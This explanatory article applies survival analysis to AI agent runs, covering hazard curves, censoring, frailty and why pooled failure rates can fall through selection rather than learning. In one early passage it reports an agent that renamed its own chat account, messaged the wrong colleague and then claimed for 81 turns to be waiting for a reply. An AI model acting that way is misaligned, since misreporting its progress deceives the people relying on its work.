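# Run-to-run differences and the apparent decline of failure hazard in AI agents

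## What does it mean for an AI agent's failure hazard to decline?

The failure hazard of an AI agent is the chance that the agent fails in the next unit of time, given that it has not failed yet. The measure comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics used to study deaths, breakdowns and relapses. Since 2025 several researchers have applied it to AI agents, and their records often show a falling hazard, meaning that an agent that has lasted a while appears less likely to fail than one that has just started. The hazard may fall because agents get better at a job as they go along, or because the weak attempts end early and only the strong ones remain. In the second case, no single attempt became safer.

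### Agents, runs and failures

An agent is a language model with software around it that lets the model act. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the simplest design, in which a program calls the model in a loop, and on each turn the model picks a tool to use, such as email or search, based on the task and what has happened so far. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls the surrounding software the harness and counts it as part of the agent, because it assembles what the model reads, carries out the tool calls and schedules the checks. The same model may therefore be more reliable in one harness than in another.

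A run is one attempt by an agent at a task or simulation, ending when the agent fails, finishes or reaches a cut-off. Two runs of the same agent on the same task usually differ, because language models normally choose their words partly at random and an odd choice early on can change everything after it.

Computing a hazard requires a time for each failure, and therefore a rule for what counts as failing. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, a primer for cancer researchers, insist that a study state what the event is and when observation starts and finishes. The event is often less obvious for an agent's failure than for a death. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different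 colleague, and then reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Depending on the rule, that run failed when the agent renamed its account, when it messaged the wrong colleague, or when the run ended.

Dating failures by the visible symptom instead of the original fault can greatly change when they appear to happen. In 95 failed runs that a language model annotated for Wang and colleagues, the fault typically occurred about a fifth of the way through, and the median gap between fault and symptom was 0.67 of the run. The same runs would therefore look more durable if failures were dated by the symptom. An analyst has to choose the dating rule before seeing the data, because choosing it afterward more or less allows them to choose the shape of the hazard too.

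Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, define failure unambiguously. Their agents play a version of the marshmallow test, in which they can take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one, and an agent fails the first time it takes the small reward. In *Vending-Bench*, a simulated vending-machine business, failure could be defined in two ways. One is the early end of the simulation, which happens if the agent cannot pay its daily fee for ten days in a row. The other is the day on which sales stop, which Backlund and Petersson also report. An agent can keep paying fees long after its sales stop, so the two definitions can give very different failure times.

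Measuring hazard also requires choosing a unit of time, which may be steps, tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), hours or simulated days. Steps are an unreliable measure because, as Wang and colleagues point out, repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into eighty, so a run is sometimes long only because it is going badly.

### Survival, hazard and half-life

Write T for the time at which a run fails. The survival function S(t) is the probability that T is later than t, or in plainer words the share of runs still going at time t. The hazard h(t) looks only at the runs that got as far as t, and gives the share of those that fail in the next unit of time. If time comes in whole weeks or steps, the two fit together by multiplication:

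S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

To still be running after three weeks, a run has to survive each week in turn. In continuous time the hazard is a rate, and the probability of surviving to time t is S(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the area under the hazard curve up to t. The survival function can therefore be calculated from the hazard function, and vice versa.

The simplest case is a constant hazard. If 20% of the surviving runs fail every week, about 51% of the original runs are left after three weeks (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The half-life, the time it takes for half the runs to fail, is therefore a little over three weeks. With a constant hazard, a run that is already ten weeks old is as likely as a new run to last another three weeks. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed this as the starting model for AI agents. He reasoned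 that a long task may be a chain of subtasks, each with the same independent chance of ending the attempt.

To let the hazard change with time, the usual next step is the Weibull curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k),

where s stretches or shrinks the time axis and the shape k sets the direction. The hazard is proportional to t^(k−1). At k = 1 it is constant and the curve reduces to the half-life model. Below 1 the hazard falls: with k = 0.6, each doubling of t multiplies it by about 0.76. Above 1 it rises, and with k = 2 it doubles whenever t doubles. Clark and colleagues give medical examples of each, with healthy people for the constant hazard, patients recovering from surgery for the falling one and leukaemia patients for the rising one. A single Weibull curve can only go one way, though. If the true hazard falls for a while and then climbs, the fitted k will be some compromise between the two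 phases and describe neither.

### A life table for 100 runs

Suppose that someone starts 100 runs of an agent in a simulated business and counts the failures week by week.

| Week | Running at the start | Fail during the week | Hazard | Running at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 30% | 70 |
| 2 | 70 | 14 | 20% | 56 |
| 3 | 56 | 7 | 12.5% | 49 |

The number of failures would drop even under a constant hazard, because fewer runs remain to fail. The hazard accounts for this by dividing failures by the number of surviving runs, and it still drops from 30% to 12.5%. Had it stayed at 30%, about 34 runs would have been left after three weeks instead of 49. The fall of 17.5 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, since its standard error is about 6 points with these numbers. A Weibull curve drawn through the survival at weeks one and three has k = 0.63, and one drawn through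 weeks one and two has k = 0.70. Both values are fitted shapes, meaning they come from the pooled records of many runs.

The fourth column gives pooled hazards, which are the failure rates each week among the runs still going. The table does not show the within-run hazard, the risk that one particular run faces as it goes on. Nobody can observe that risk directly, because a run fails at most once. *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation* (Bartlett, Magirr and Morris, 2026) warns medical readers against confusing the two. It describes a hazard as the event rate among the survivors at each time, which should not generally be taken for a risk common to every individual in the study.

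The marshmallow experiment shows the same pattern in a much larger sample. Bogdanov and colleagues report that in 84,540 runs, 6.2% took the small reward at the first opportunity and 17.6% took it at some point. The later failures average out to a hazard of under 1% per remaining step. But the runs come from eight models under 64 combinations of conditions, and the paper contrasts highly reliable models with others that fail mostly at the start. After the early failures, the surviving runs come disproportionately from the reliable models, so the decline is not good evidence that waiting makes an agent more likely to keep waiting.

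### Runs that stop before they fail

Few experiments continue until every run has failed. A run that stops for another reason is censored, meaning the analyst knows only that it lasted at least that long without failing. Runs that have not yet failed are censored at step 20 in the marshmallow experiment and at 2,000 messages in *Vending-Bench*.

Survival analysis counts such runs in the denominator while they are under observation and then drops them. Suppose ten of the 70 runs that survived the first week hit a message limit at the end of it. Sixty runs then enter the second week, and if 12 of them fail, the hazard is 20%, as before. Counting the ten as failures would raise the first week's hazard to 40%. Counting them as survivors of the second week, which they never entered, would lower that week's hazard to 17%.

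This only works if the censored runs had the same prospects as the ones that stayed. Clark and colleagues call such censoring noninformative, and their counterexample is a patient who leaves a trial because the drug is making them ill. The same problem can arise with agents when the limit counts messages but the clock counts simulated days, because runs that use many messages per day are censored first. If those are mostly runs in trouble that keep redoing the same work, the limit removes them just before they would have failed, and the estimated hazard at later times is too low.

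### Two candidate explanations

Take the life table at face value, with no censoring at all. What could bring the hazard down from 30% to 12.5%?

One possible explanation is selection, since the 100 runs may have differed in quality from the start. In some, the agent chose an unreliable supplier on the first day or misread the rules, and most of those runs had failed by the end of week one. The runs left in week three are the better ones, and they may have been just as safe in week one as they are now. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) gives the example of released prisoners, whose rate of reoffending declines with time since release. This could happen even if no former prisoner becomes less likely to reoffend. If there are two groups, the reformed and the incorrigible, each with a constant hazard, the overall rate declines only because the incorrigible return to prison first.

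The other possible explanation is learning within a run, where earlier events in a run lower that run's own hazard. By week three, for example, the agent may have notes on which suppliers deliver and which prices lead to sales, and those notes may help it avoid failure. This counts as learning even if the model's weights don't change, since a file that the agent can reread is enough.

A run's own hazard might also fall because the start of the scenario is its hardest part. If an agent running a business has to find suppliers in the first week and only reorder from them afterwards, the job gets easier after that week whether or not the agent has learned anything. Selection and learning can also operate together, in which case the question is how much each contributes.

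### Simulations and task suites

The evidence on agents comes in two forms, and only one, the long simulation, resembles a life table. Each run in a long simulation has a failure date or a censoring date, measured in time within the simulation. Every run that survives to week three was also running in week two.

A task suite is a collection of separate tasks, some short and some long, and each run records only whether the agent completed the task. The best-known example comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the agent gets six independent, automatically scored runs at each task, and that a task's length is its human time, the time a skilled person needs to complete it. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the work and takes the geometric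 mean of the successful times. Where reliable timings are missing, it uses estimates. Human time therefore measures the task and is a poor guide to how long the agent worked, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Plotting the agent's success rate against human time gives a downward-sloping success curve that looks like a survival curve. If we treat it as one, "completes half of all two-hour tasks" becomes "half of all runs have not failed after two hours". But no one has observed those runs at the one-hour mark, and the curve's one-hour point comes from other tasks. This reading depends on what Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, calls the prefix assumption, which is that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a standalone one-hour task. It is far from obvious that this holds for METR's tasks, which are meant to be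 coherent pieces of work that do not split into independent parts.

The distinction matters because the strongest claim in this area rests on task-suite data. Ord gave up his constant-hazard model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after others fitted Weibull curves to METR's results and found a shape parameter k below 1, which means the hazard declines. Zhao replies that comparing different tasks cannot separate a hazard that changes during a task from differences between tasks.

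### Run frailty and task frailty

Statisticians call the hidden differences behind a selection effect "frailty", and define it as an unobserved multiplier on a hazard. The term goes back to *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality* (Vaupel, Manton and Stallard, 1979). If the baseline hazard at time t is h₀(t), a unit with frailty Z has the hazard Z × h₀(t), so a unit with Z = 2 has twice the baseline risk at every moment. For AI agents, the unit may be a run or a task.

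Run frailty is specific to a single run, such as the one with the bad supplier, and takes a new value each time the simulation is restarted. All runs of a task share the same task frailty. For example, a program with an obscure bug is as hard to fix on the sixth attempt as on the first. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that frailty differs greatly between tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

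When all runs go through the same simulated business, they have the same task frailty, so any selection must come from differences in run frailty. In a task suite, both kinds of frailty vary, and selection occurs even without any run dropping out. The success rate at each length averages over easy and hard tasks, and nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy ones. As Ord noted in a footnote to his 2025 paper, the curve then flattens as if the hazard were declining, even if it is constant on every task.

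## How can the pooled hazard fall when no single run becomes safer?

Suppose an agent is run 1,000 times in a simulated business. Half the runs are robust, with a constant hazard of 0.01 a day, and half are fragile, with a constant hazard of 0.20 a day. The pooled hazard starts at the average of the two, 0.105 a day, and then falls quickly.

| Day | Robust runs left | Fragile runs left | Robust share of survivors | Pooled hazard per day |
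|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 50% | 0.105 |
| 5 | 476 | 184 | 72% | 0.063 |
| 10 | 452 | 68 | 87% | 0.035 |
| 20 | 409 | 9 | 98% | 0.014 |
| 30 | 370 | 1 | 99.7% | 0.011 |

Within each half, the fraction of runs left is S(t) = exp(−ht). The pooled hazard is the average of 0.01 and 0.20, weighted by the number of survivors of each kind. On day 10, it is 0.87 × 0.01 + 0.13 × 0.20, or about 0.035. By day 30, nearly every fragile run has failed, and the pooled hazard is close to that of the robust runs alone.

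Someone with only the failure dates would see the hazard drop by 90% in a month. A Weibull curve fitted through the survival at days 10 and 30 has a shape of 0.38, even though each run has a shape of exactly 1.

The falling curve is still the right one for forecasting. A new run of unknown kind has an even chance of lasting 11 days, while a run that has reached day 30 has an even chance of lasting another 69 days. It makes sense to trust the older run more, even though it was almost certainly just as safe on its first day as it is now.

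The timing of the fall depends on the mix of fragile and robust runs. If 90% of the runs are fragile, the pooled hazard starts at 0.181, declines slowly at first and drops fastest around day 12, when half the surviving runs are robust and half are fragile. On a chart, this could easily be mistaken for agents learning something in their second week.

### The slope of the pooled hazard

A general rule gives the size of the effect. Let πᵢ be the share of survivors that belong to type i, and hᵢ the hazard of that type. The pooled hazard m is the weighted average Σ πᵢhᵢ. Both the shares and the hazards can change over time, so by the product rule

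dm/dt = Σ πᵢ (dhᵢ/dt) + Σ hᵢ (dπᵢ/dt).

The first sum is the average slope of the survivors' own hazards. To work out the second, note that runs of type i disappear at the rate hᵢ while the group as a whole shrinks at the rate m. The share of type i therefore changes at the rate −πᵢ(hᵢ − m). Putting this into the second sum gives −(Σ πᵢhᵢ² − m²), and the expression in brackets is the variance of the hazards among survivors. So:

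slope of the pooled hazard = average slope of the survivors' own hazards − variance of those hazards among survivors.

Learning within a run would appear in the first term, and so would a job that gets easier by itself. The variance is the selection effect. The differences are squared because a fragile run's extra hazard both makes the run leave the pool sooner and determines how much the average drops when it does.

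In the two-type example the first term is zero, and the variance is π(1 − π) × 0.19², where π is the robust share. That comes to 0.0090 on day 0, 0.0041 on day 10 and 0.0001 on day 30. The pooled hazard therefore falls by 0.009 a day at first and is almost flat by day 30, because selection has by then removed most of the differences between runs that drive the decline.

Vaupel and Zhang (2010), in *Attrition in heterogeneous cohorts*, prove the rule for any number of types, including a continuous range of them. Vaupel had presented it at a conference in 1992. It is a special case of a more general equation, and George Price devised a version of that equation in 1970 to analyse genetic change. The rule holds even if frailty is not a fixed multiplier, and each run's hazard can rise, fall, or do both in turn.

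The pooled hazard can therefore fall even while every run gets worse. Vaupel and Zhang give an example in which the "failure" is a first birth. Half of a group of childless women are married, with a first-birth rate of 0.5 a year, and half are unmarried, with a rate of 0.1. Both rates are rising by 0.02 a year. The variance of the rates across the group is 0.04, which is subtracted from the 0.02 rise, so the rate for the whole group is falling by 0.02 a year.

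Mortgage analysts call this effect burnout. Borrowers in an older pool of loans tend to repay early less often than borrowers in a new one. *Mortgage Burnout and Selection Effects in Heterogeneous Cox Hazard Models* (Lesniewski, 2026) explains burnout with the same rule, then extends the analysis to hazards that vary randomly over time. That may be more realistic for agents too, since a run can be more likely to fail at some times than at others.

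### Gamma frailty

Two types are easy to calculate with, but the quality of runs probably varies by degree. In the usual model for this, from the 1979 paper by Vaupel and colleagues, all runs share the same baseline hazard h(t), and their frailty Z follows a gamma distribution (a flexible family of curves for positive quantities) with mean 1 and variance σ². Runs with Z near 0 hardly ever fail, and a few runs have a Z several times the average.

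The gamma distribution makes the calculation short. With a = 1/σ², the density of frailty at the start is proportional to z^(a−1) × exp(−az). A run with frailty z survives to time t with probability exp(−zH(t)), where H(t) is the cumulative baseline hazard, the area under h up to t. Multiplying the two gives z^(a−1) × exp(−(a + H(t))z), which is another gamma curve, with mean a/(a + H(t)). The average frailty of the survivors is therefore 1/(1 + σ²H(t)), and

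pooled hazard = h(t) / (1 + σ²H(t)).

Another reason to choose the gamma distribution, besides convenience, is that a wide family of other frailty distributions comes to resemble it among the last survivors (Vaupel and Missov, 2014, *Unobserved population heterogeneity*).

If h is constant, H(t) = ht and the pooled hazard is h/(1 + σ²ht), which falls from the start. With h = 0.1 a day and σ² = 1, it drops from 0.1 to 0.05 by day 10 and to 0.025 by day 30, and keeps falling towards zero. In the two-type example it could never go below 0.01. It can here because a gamma distribution includes runs with frailty arbitrarily close to zero, and eventually those are the ones left. Reliability engineers call the resulting distribution of lifetimes the Lomax distribution, and Rahmouni (2025), in *From exponential-geometric to Lomax*, notes that it suits the long-tailed failure times common in reliability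 data.

Selection alone can closely reproduce the life table for 100 runs, in which the weekly hazard fell from 30% to 12.5%. If each run has a constant hazard, with an average of 0.51 a week across runs and σ² = 1.94, the formula gives 70, 57 and 49 surviving runs after one, two and three weeks. The table had 70, 56 and 49. But this explanation requires runs to differ a lot, with a standard deviation of frailty about 1.4 times the mean.

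#### Runs that all get worse

Now let the baseline be h(t) = 2t, so every run's hazard rises steadily. Then H(t) = t², and the pooled hazard is 2t/(1 + σ²t²). Its slope has the same sign as 1 − σ²t², so the pooled hazard rises until t = 1/σ and falls after that.

With σ = 1, the pooled hazard peaks at 1.0 when t = 1, then falls to 0.8 at t = 2 and 0.38 at t = 5. Over the same period, the hazard of a run with average frailty rises from 2 to 4 to 10. The rule from the previous section explains the peak. At t = 1, the survivors' hazards are rising at an average rate of 1 and the variance of those hazards is also 1, so the two cancel. After that, the average rate is smaller than the variance, so the pooled hazard falls.

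The pooled hazard peaks later when runs differ less. With σ = 1, half of the runs are still going at the peak, but with σ = 0.5 the peak comes at t = 2, when only one run in 16 is left. An experiment of ordinary size would then have few failures left from which to detect the decline. So if selection makes the pooled hazard fall while most runs are still going, the runs must differ a great deal.

Hazard curves that rise and then fall are common in medicine. Lindqvist (2021), in *Heterogeneity*, gives the example of cancer patients' mortality after diagnosis, and thinks the patients' prospects probably differed from the outset. Vaupel and Yashin offer a similar explanation for divorce rates, which also rise in the first years of marriage and then fall. They reproduce this pattern without a "seven-year itch", using a population in which 95% of couples have a risk of divorce that rises every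 year and 5% never divorce.

#### Comparing two agents

Gamma frailty also distorts comparisons between agents. Suppose agent B has twice the baseline hazard of agent A at every moment, and σ² = 1 for both. At first B's pooled hazard is double A's, but B loses its fragile runs sooner. By the time A's cumulative baseline hazard reaches 1, the ratio has fallen to 1.33, and it then approaches 1. B therefore appears to be catching up with A, even though its baseline hazard is still double.

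If B's runs also vary more than A's, the pooled hazard curves can cross. Under a formula from Vaupel and Missov, with σ² = 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B, they cross when 64% of A's runs and 54% of B's are still going. After that, B has the lower pooled hazard, although a run of B has twice the hazard of a run of A with the same frailty. Comparing the late survivors of two agents is therefore a poor way to tell which agent is better on long jobs.

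### Air conditioners, mortality and lemons

Engineers encountered this problem before demographers named it. In *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (2000, reprinted from 1963), Proschan studied the air-conditioning systems of a fleet of jet airliners. The times between failures, pooled over the fleet, seemed to show a decreasing failure rate, as if the equipment improved with use. Within each aircraft, the failure rate was constant, but it differed from one aircraft to the next.

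The hard part was showing that the aircraft really differed. As the University of Surrey's *Christmas, the perfect time to read up on the failure statistics* (2013) explains, failures are so random that one aircraft can have more of them than another by luck alone. Proschan could separate real differences from luck because mechanics repaired the equipment and it failed again, which gave him a series of failure times for every aircraft. A run of an AI agent fails only once, so it is harder to tell whether runs really differ or some were just unlucky.

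Adults become more likely to die as they age, but the frail die first. This selection makes the death rate of the whole group rise more slowly than the risk of any one person. Vaupel and colleagues concluded in 1979 that standard life tables underestimate how fast individuals age. Their calculations with Swedish data suggested that the errors could be important, especially in old age.

Later work shows how large the gap between individual and group risk may be. Vaupel and Zhang fitted a gamma frailty model to the mortality of Japanese women over 50 between 1980 and 2008. In the fitted model, each woman's risk from ageing grows by about 14% a year throughout her life, while the group's death rate levels off towards a ceiling of 0.73 a year. The 14% figure depends on the assumed model.

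Vaupel and colleagues also found that standard methods overestimate the benefit of health and safety measures. A likely reason is that the people these measures save are frailer than average. When frailty follows a gamma distribution, those who die at any moment have 1 + σ² times the average frailty of those still alive, so at σ² = 1 they are twice as frail.

Six years later Vaupel and Yashin collected examples of such misleading patterns, most of them with only two types, because two are enough to produce almost all of the patterns. One example concerns the "bathtub" curve of reliability engineering, in which a hazard falls, stays low and finally rises. Vaupel and Yashin get a similar curve from a mixture in which half of the devices are defective, with a high constant hazard, and the other half wear out steadily, although engineers often read the curve as a single device settling in and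 later wearing out. They add that someone who watched only for a short time would see only the decline. An analyst of AI agents is in the same position when a simulation is cut off early.

An improvement can also look like a setback. Suppose that in the two-type example a fix halves the hazard of the fragile runs, but only for the first ten days. The fix helps, since 636 runs reach day 10 instead of 520. But 184 of the survivors are fragile instead of 68, so the pooled hazard just after day 10 is 0.065 instead of 0.035. A developer who looked only at the later stage would conclude that the fix had made the agent worse.

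Randomly assigning runs to two versions of an agent does not prevent this. The groups start out alike but diverge once one version loses its fragile runs faster. Vaupel and Yashin make the same point about medical trials. If a treatment lowers frail patients' risk by a constant amount and does nothing for the others, its measured effect on the hazard shrinks as frail patients die in both groups, and a careless experimenter would conclude that the treatment wears off.

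### The Lindy effect

The same mathematics explains the Lindy effect, the observation that the longer a book or play has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue to last. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that the effect also appears when each object's hazard is constant but hazards differ between objects. Nassim Taleb's book *Antifragile* connects the effect with things that grow stronger under stress, but Ord's result doesn't require any object to do so.

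Ord starts from Pierre-Simon Laplace's urn, which contains an unknown proportion of black and white balls. Someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back. If every proportion was equally likely beforehand, then after n white balls in a row the chance that the next one is black is 1/(n + 2). The urn's contents never change, but this chance falls with each white ball because each one is further evidence that the urn contains few black balls.

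In continuous time, Ord considers constant hazards spread evenly between zero and some maximum. After a while, the pooled hazard at time t is close to 1/t, whatever the maximum. A run that has lasted 30 days would then have a hazard of about one in 30 per day and an even chance of lasting 30 days more. The calculation is the same whether the spread describes a real population or an observer's uncertainty about a single object. For the single object, Ord describes the increase in robustness as evidential rather than causal, because the observer has learned something about an object that has not changed.

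The pooled hazard can fall even when every object's hazard rises. If each hazard grows as some power of time, such as t or t², and the objects differ in scale as before, the pooled hazard ends up falling in proportion to 1/t. Exponential growth is too fast for this, which may be why people do not show the Lindy effect. The effect also fades if every object's hazard stays above some minimum greater than zero, because the pooled hazard eventually levels off, as it does at 0.01 in the two-type example. The same should happen with AI agents, since no run is likely to be perfectly safe.

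Ord describes another mechanism, proposed by Taleb, in which every object starts with the same robustness. That robustness then moves up and down at random, and the object fails when it drops below a threshold. The objects that have lasted longest are likely to be far above the threshold, so they are likely to last longer still. A simulated business that fails when it runs out of money has roughly this structure. Some surviving runs are safer than they were on the first day because they have more cash, but this may be due to luck rather than anything the agent learned.

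This case does not fit neatly under either selection or learning. Earlier events in the run have lowered the run's own hazard without making the agent better at its job. For an agent that runs a business, it would therefore help to know each run's cash balance as well as its age.

### What mixing cannot do

Selection is testable to some extent because it cannot make the pooled hazard rise. If every run has a constant hazard, the average slope in the rule is zero, and because a variance cannot be negative, the pooled hazard can only fall or stay level, whatever the mixture. Proschan used a more general theorem that mixing hazards that never rise gives a pooled hazard that never rises either.

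If the pooled hazard rises by too much to be due to chance, and censoring has not removed the safer runs first, at least some runs must therefore be getting more dangerous as they go on. Zhao applies the same reasoning to the success curves of task suites, where tasks that all have constant hazards cannot produce a curve whose hazard rises at first. A fall in the pooled hazard, however, is compatible with runs that improve, stay the same or get worse.

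Constant failure rates can produce a rising hazard, but only through changes inside a run. Vaupel and Yashin discuss a machine with two components that fail at constant rates of 0.1 and 0.05. Either component can keep the machine running, so it fails only when both have failed, and its hazard starts at zero. The hazard climbs as it becomes more likely that only one component is left. It rises above 0.05 for a time, then falls back towards 0.05, because a machine that is still working after a long time is probably relying on the component with the lower failure rate. An agent with two suppliers, either of which could keep its shop open, would have a hazard of the same form.

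Hidden damage has a similar effect. In another model from the same paper, healthy individuals become frail at a constant rate λ and never recover. Healthy individuals die at rate μ₁, and frail ones die at a higher rate. If everyone starts healthy, the pooled hazard rises from μ₁ as frail individuals accumulate. If λ is less than the difference between the two death rates, the pooled hazard approaches μ₁ + λ, which does not depend on how quickly the frail die. In one numerical example, halving the death rate of the frail hardly changed the long-run hazard, while halving λ lowered it by 30%.

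Agents whose faults surface long after they occur, as in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, may be in this situation. If failures are dated by when the symptom appears, the early hazard will be low because damaged runs have not yet had time to fail visibly. Selection between robust and fragile runs would lower the pooled hazard over the same period, and the pooled curve would show only the two effects combined.

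## Can learning and selection leave identical failure records?

Learning and selection can leave identical failure records, as an urn model devised by the mathematician George Pólya shows. Suppose the urn starts with nine success balls and one failure ball, and each step of a run is one random draw. After each draw, the ball goes back into the urn with another of the same kind. The run ends when a failure ball is drawn.

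After n successes the urn holds 9 + n success balls and still one failure ball, so the next step fails with probability 1/(10 + n). That is 10% at the start, 5% after ten successes and 2% after forty. All runs start identical, and each becomes safer because of its own earlier successes, so this is learning within a run.

The pooled hazard can fall exactly as it does with the urn even if the runs learn nothing. This happens when each run has a fixed chance p of failing at every step, and p varies between runs according to a Beta(1, 9) distribution, which has the density 9(1 − p)^8 between 0 and 1. The average p is 10%, half the runs have a p below 7.4%, and 4% have a p above 30%. The pooled hazard falls because runs with a high p tend to fail first.

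| Successes so far | Runs left of 1,000 | Chance of failing at the next step | If runs learn: balls in each surviving urn | If runs differ: survivors with p below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10% | 9 success, 1 failure | 37% |
| 10 | 474 | 5% | 19 success, 1 failure | 62% |
| 40 | 184 | 2% | 49 success, 1 failure | 92% |
| 90 | 91 | 1% | 99 success, 1 failure | 99% |

An analyst who has only the failure dates sees the first three columns, which are the same in both cases.

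### Why the records match

With the urn, the probability of surviving n steps is

9/10 × 10/11 × 11/12 × … × (8 + n)/(9 + n).

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves 9/(9 + n). In the mixture, a run with failure chance p survives n steps with probability (1 − p)^n. Averaging over all the runs gives

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n × 9(1 − p)^8 dp = 9/(9 + n).

The two survival functions agree at every step, so collecting more runs would not help.

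Recording failures after the first would not distinguish learning from selection either. Suppose a run continues after each failure, with an extra failure ball in its urn. The sequence success, success, failure has probability 9/10 × 10/11 × 1/12. For failure, success, success it is 1/10 × 9/11 × 10/12. Both are about 6.8%, because the numerators are the same numbers in a different order. In general, any sequence with s successes and f failures has probability 9 × f! × (8 + s)!/(9 + s + f)!, whatever the order. The mixture gives the same probability, which is the integral of p^f × (1 − p)^s × 9(1 − p)^8.

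Statisticians call a sequence exchangeable if reordering it never changes its probability. De Finetti's theorem states that every infinite exchangeable sequence of successes and failures has the same probabilities as some mixture of fixed chances. *deFinetti's Theorem* gives the usual reading, in which someone picks a probability p and then flips a coin with that p over and over. *Some arithmetic properties of Pólya's urn* (2021) shows that for Pólya's urn, p follows a Beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls of each color.

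The sequence has to be infinite. If an urn holds one success ball and one failure ball and you draw both without replacement, the two orders are equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable. But the second draw always differs from the first, which no mixture of coins can guarantee.

The theorem is about probabilities, not their causes. Nobody picks a p when filling Pólya's urn, but as *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) notes, the share of each colour in the urn converges to a random limit. If runs could continue after failures, urns that started identical would each settle at a different failure rate, mostly because of their early draws.

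*Extreme shock models* (2010) also describes the starting balls as prior knowledge and the added balls as updates to it. If Pólya's urn starts with one ball of each colour, the chance of failure after n successes is 1/(n + 2), because the run has become safer. Laplace's urn gives the same chance even though its contents never change, because an observer has become more confident in the run.

### One life table, many within-run hazards

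The Beta distribution makes the match neat, but the problem is much more general. Any pooled hazard could come from identical runs that all have exactly that hazard. It could also come from runs that differ by any amount, provided that their own hazards may change over time. Under gamma frailty with variance σ², a pooled hazard m(t) with cumulative value M(t) requires the baseline

h(t) = m(t) × exp(σ²M(t)).

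In the life table, 70, 56 and 49 of 100 runs were left after one, two and three weeks. The next table shows how much cumulative hazard a run of average frailty must build up each week to produce those numbers exactly. The figures can exceed 1 because they are areas under a hazard curve, not probabilities.

| Frailty variance σ² | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
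| 1 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| 1.94 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 1.50 | 1.79 |

The within-run hazard falls steeply in the first row, stays roughly level in the third and more than doubles in the last. All four rows fit the 100 runs perfectly, so the failure dates can't be used to choose between them. An analyst who reports only one row has assumed how much runs differ or how their hazards change.

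### True and apparent contagion

Statisticians first argued about this problem when studying factory accidents. *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings* (Greenwood and Yule, 1920) includes data on 648 women who made high-explosive shells. Over five weeks, 447 had no accidents and 21 had three, compared with the 406 and 7 expected by chance alone. This pattern could arise because an accident changes a worker's later risk or because the workers' risks differed from the beginning. Greenwood and Yule thought that both were probably involved.

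They derived formulas for both explanations, but those for the first were too laborious to be of much use. For the second, they assumed for convenience that workers' accident rates followed a gamma distribution. This version needed only the mean and variance of the accident counts, and it predicted 442 women with no accident and 14 with three. It became the standard model of accident proneness, and some employers tried to keep people with bad records out of dangerous jobs. The model's good fit did not justify this, because no one had compared it with a workable version of the first explanation.

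Other researchers made the opposite mistake. Pólya had meant his urn as a model of contagion, in which each event makes the next more likely, and it became customary to infer real contagion whenever his distribution fitted the data. William Feller's *On a general class of "contagious" distributions* (1943) had brought Pólya's distribution and those of Greenwood and Yule into one class. In *On the Theory of Stochastic Processes, with Particular Reference to Applications*, Feller argued that a good fit does not justify inferring contagion, and he credited the point to Ove Lundberg. Greenwood and Yule had already derived the same distribution for workers whose risks differ but never change. Accident researchers now speak of true contagion when events alter later risk, and of apparent contagion when people only differ in their risk.

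Feller also gives the continuous-time version of the urn. A worker who has had k accidents by time t has the accident rate (1 + kd)/(1 + td), where d measures the strength of contagion. Before the first accident the rate is 1/(1 + td), which is the pooled hazard under gamma frailty with a constant baseline of 1 and σ² = d. The same formula therefore describes both a group of workers whose accident rates differ but stay constant and a group of identical workers who each become safer with every accident-free day.

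Feller also gives the example of football, where the number of goals per game looks contagious. Scoring may make a team more likely to score again, or some teams may be better than others. He expected a combination of the two to be closest to the truth in most cases.

### Heterogeneity and state dependence

Economists met the same problem in employment records. People who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed later, perhaps because unemployment harms their prospects or because their prospects were already worse. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, calls the first explanation true state dependence, meaning that an otherwise identical person without the earlier spell would behave differently later. The second is spurious state dependence, which arises from unmeasured differences between people, or heterogeneity. For AI agents, learning within a run is a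 form of state dependence, while selection results from heterogeneity.

Heckman found evidence of both in the employment of married women. Among women past their childbearing years, earlier work affected current work even after he allowed for unmeasured differences of a very general form. Methods that handled those differences badly greatly overstated the effect of earlier work. For agents, too, the question is likely to be how much each source contributes to a decline.

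Heckman credits Grace Bates and Jerzy Neyman with showing that accident totals cannot separate the explanations and that researchers need each person's history of events. When a record stops at the first failure, every run that reaches step 41 has the same history of 40 successes, so researchers cannot compare survivors with different histories.

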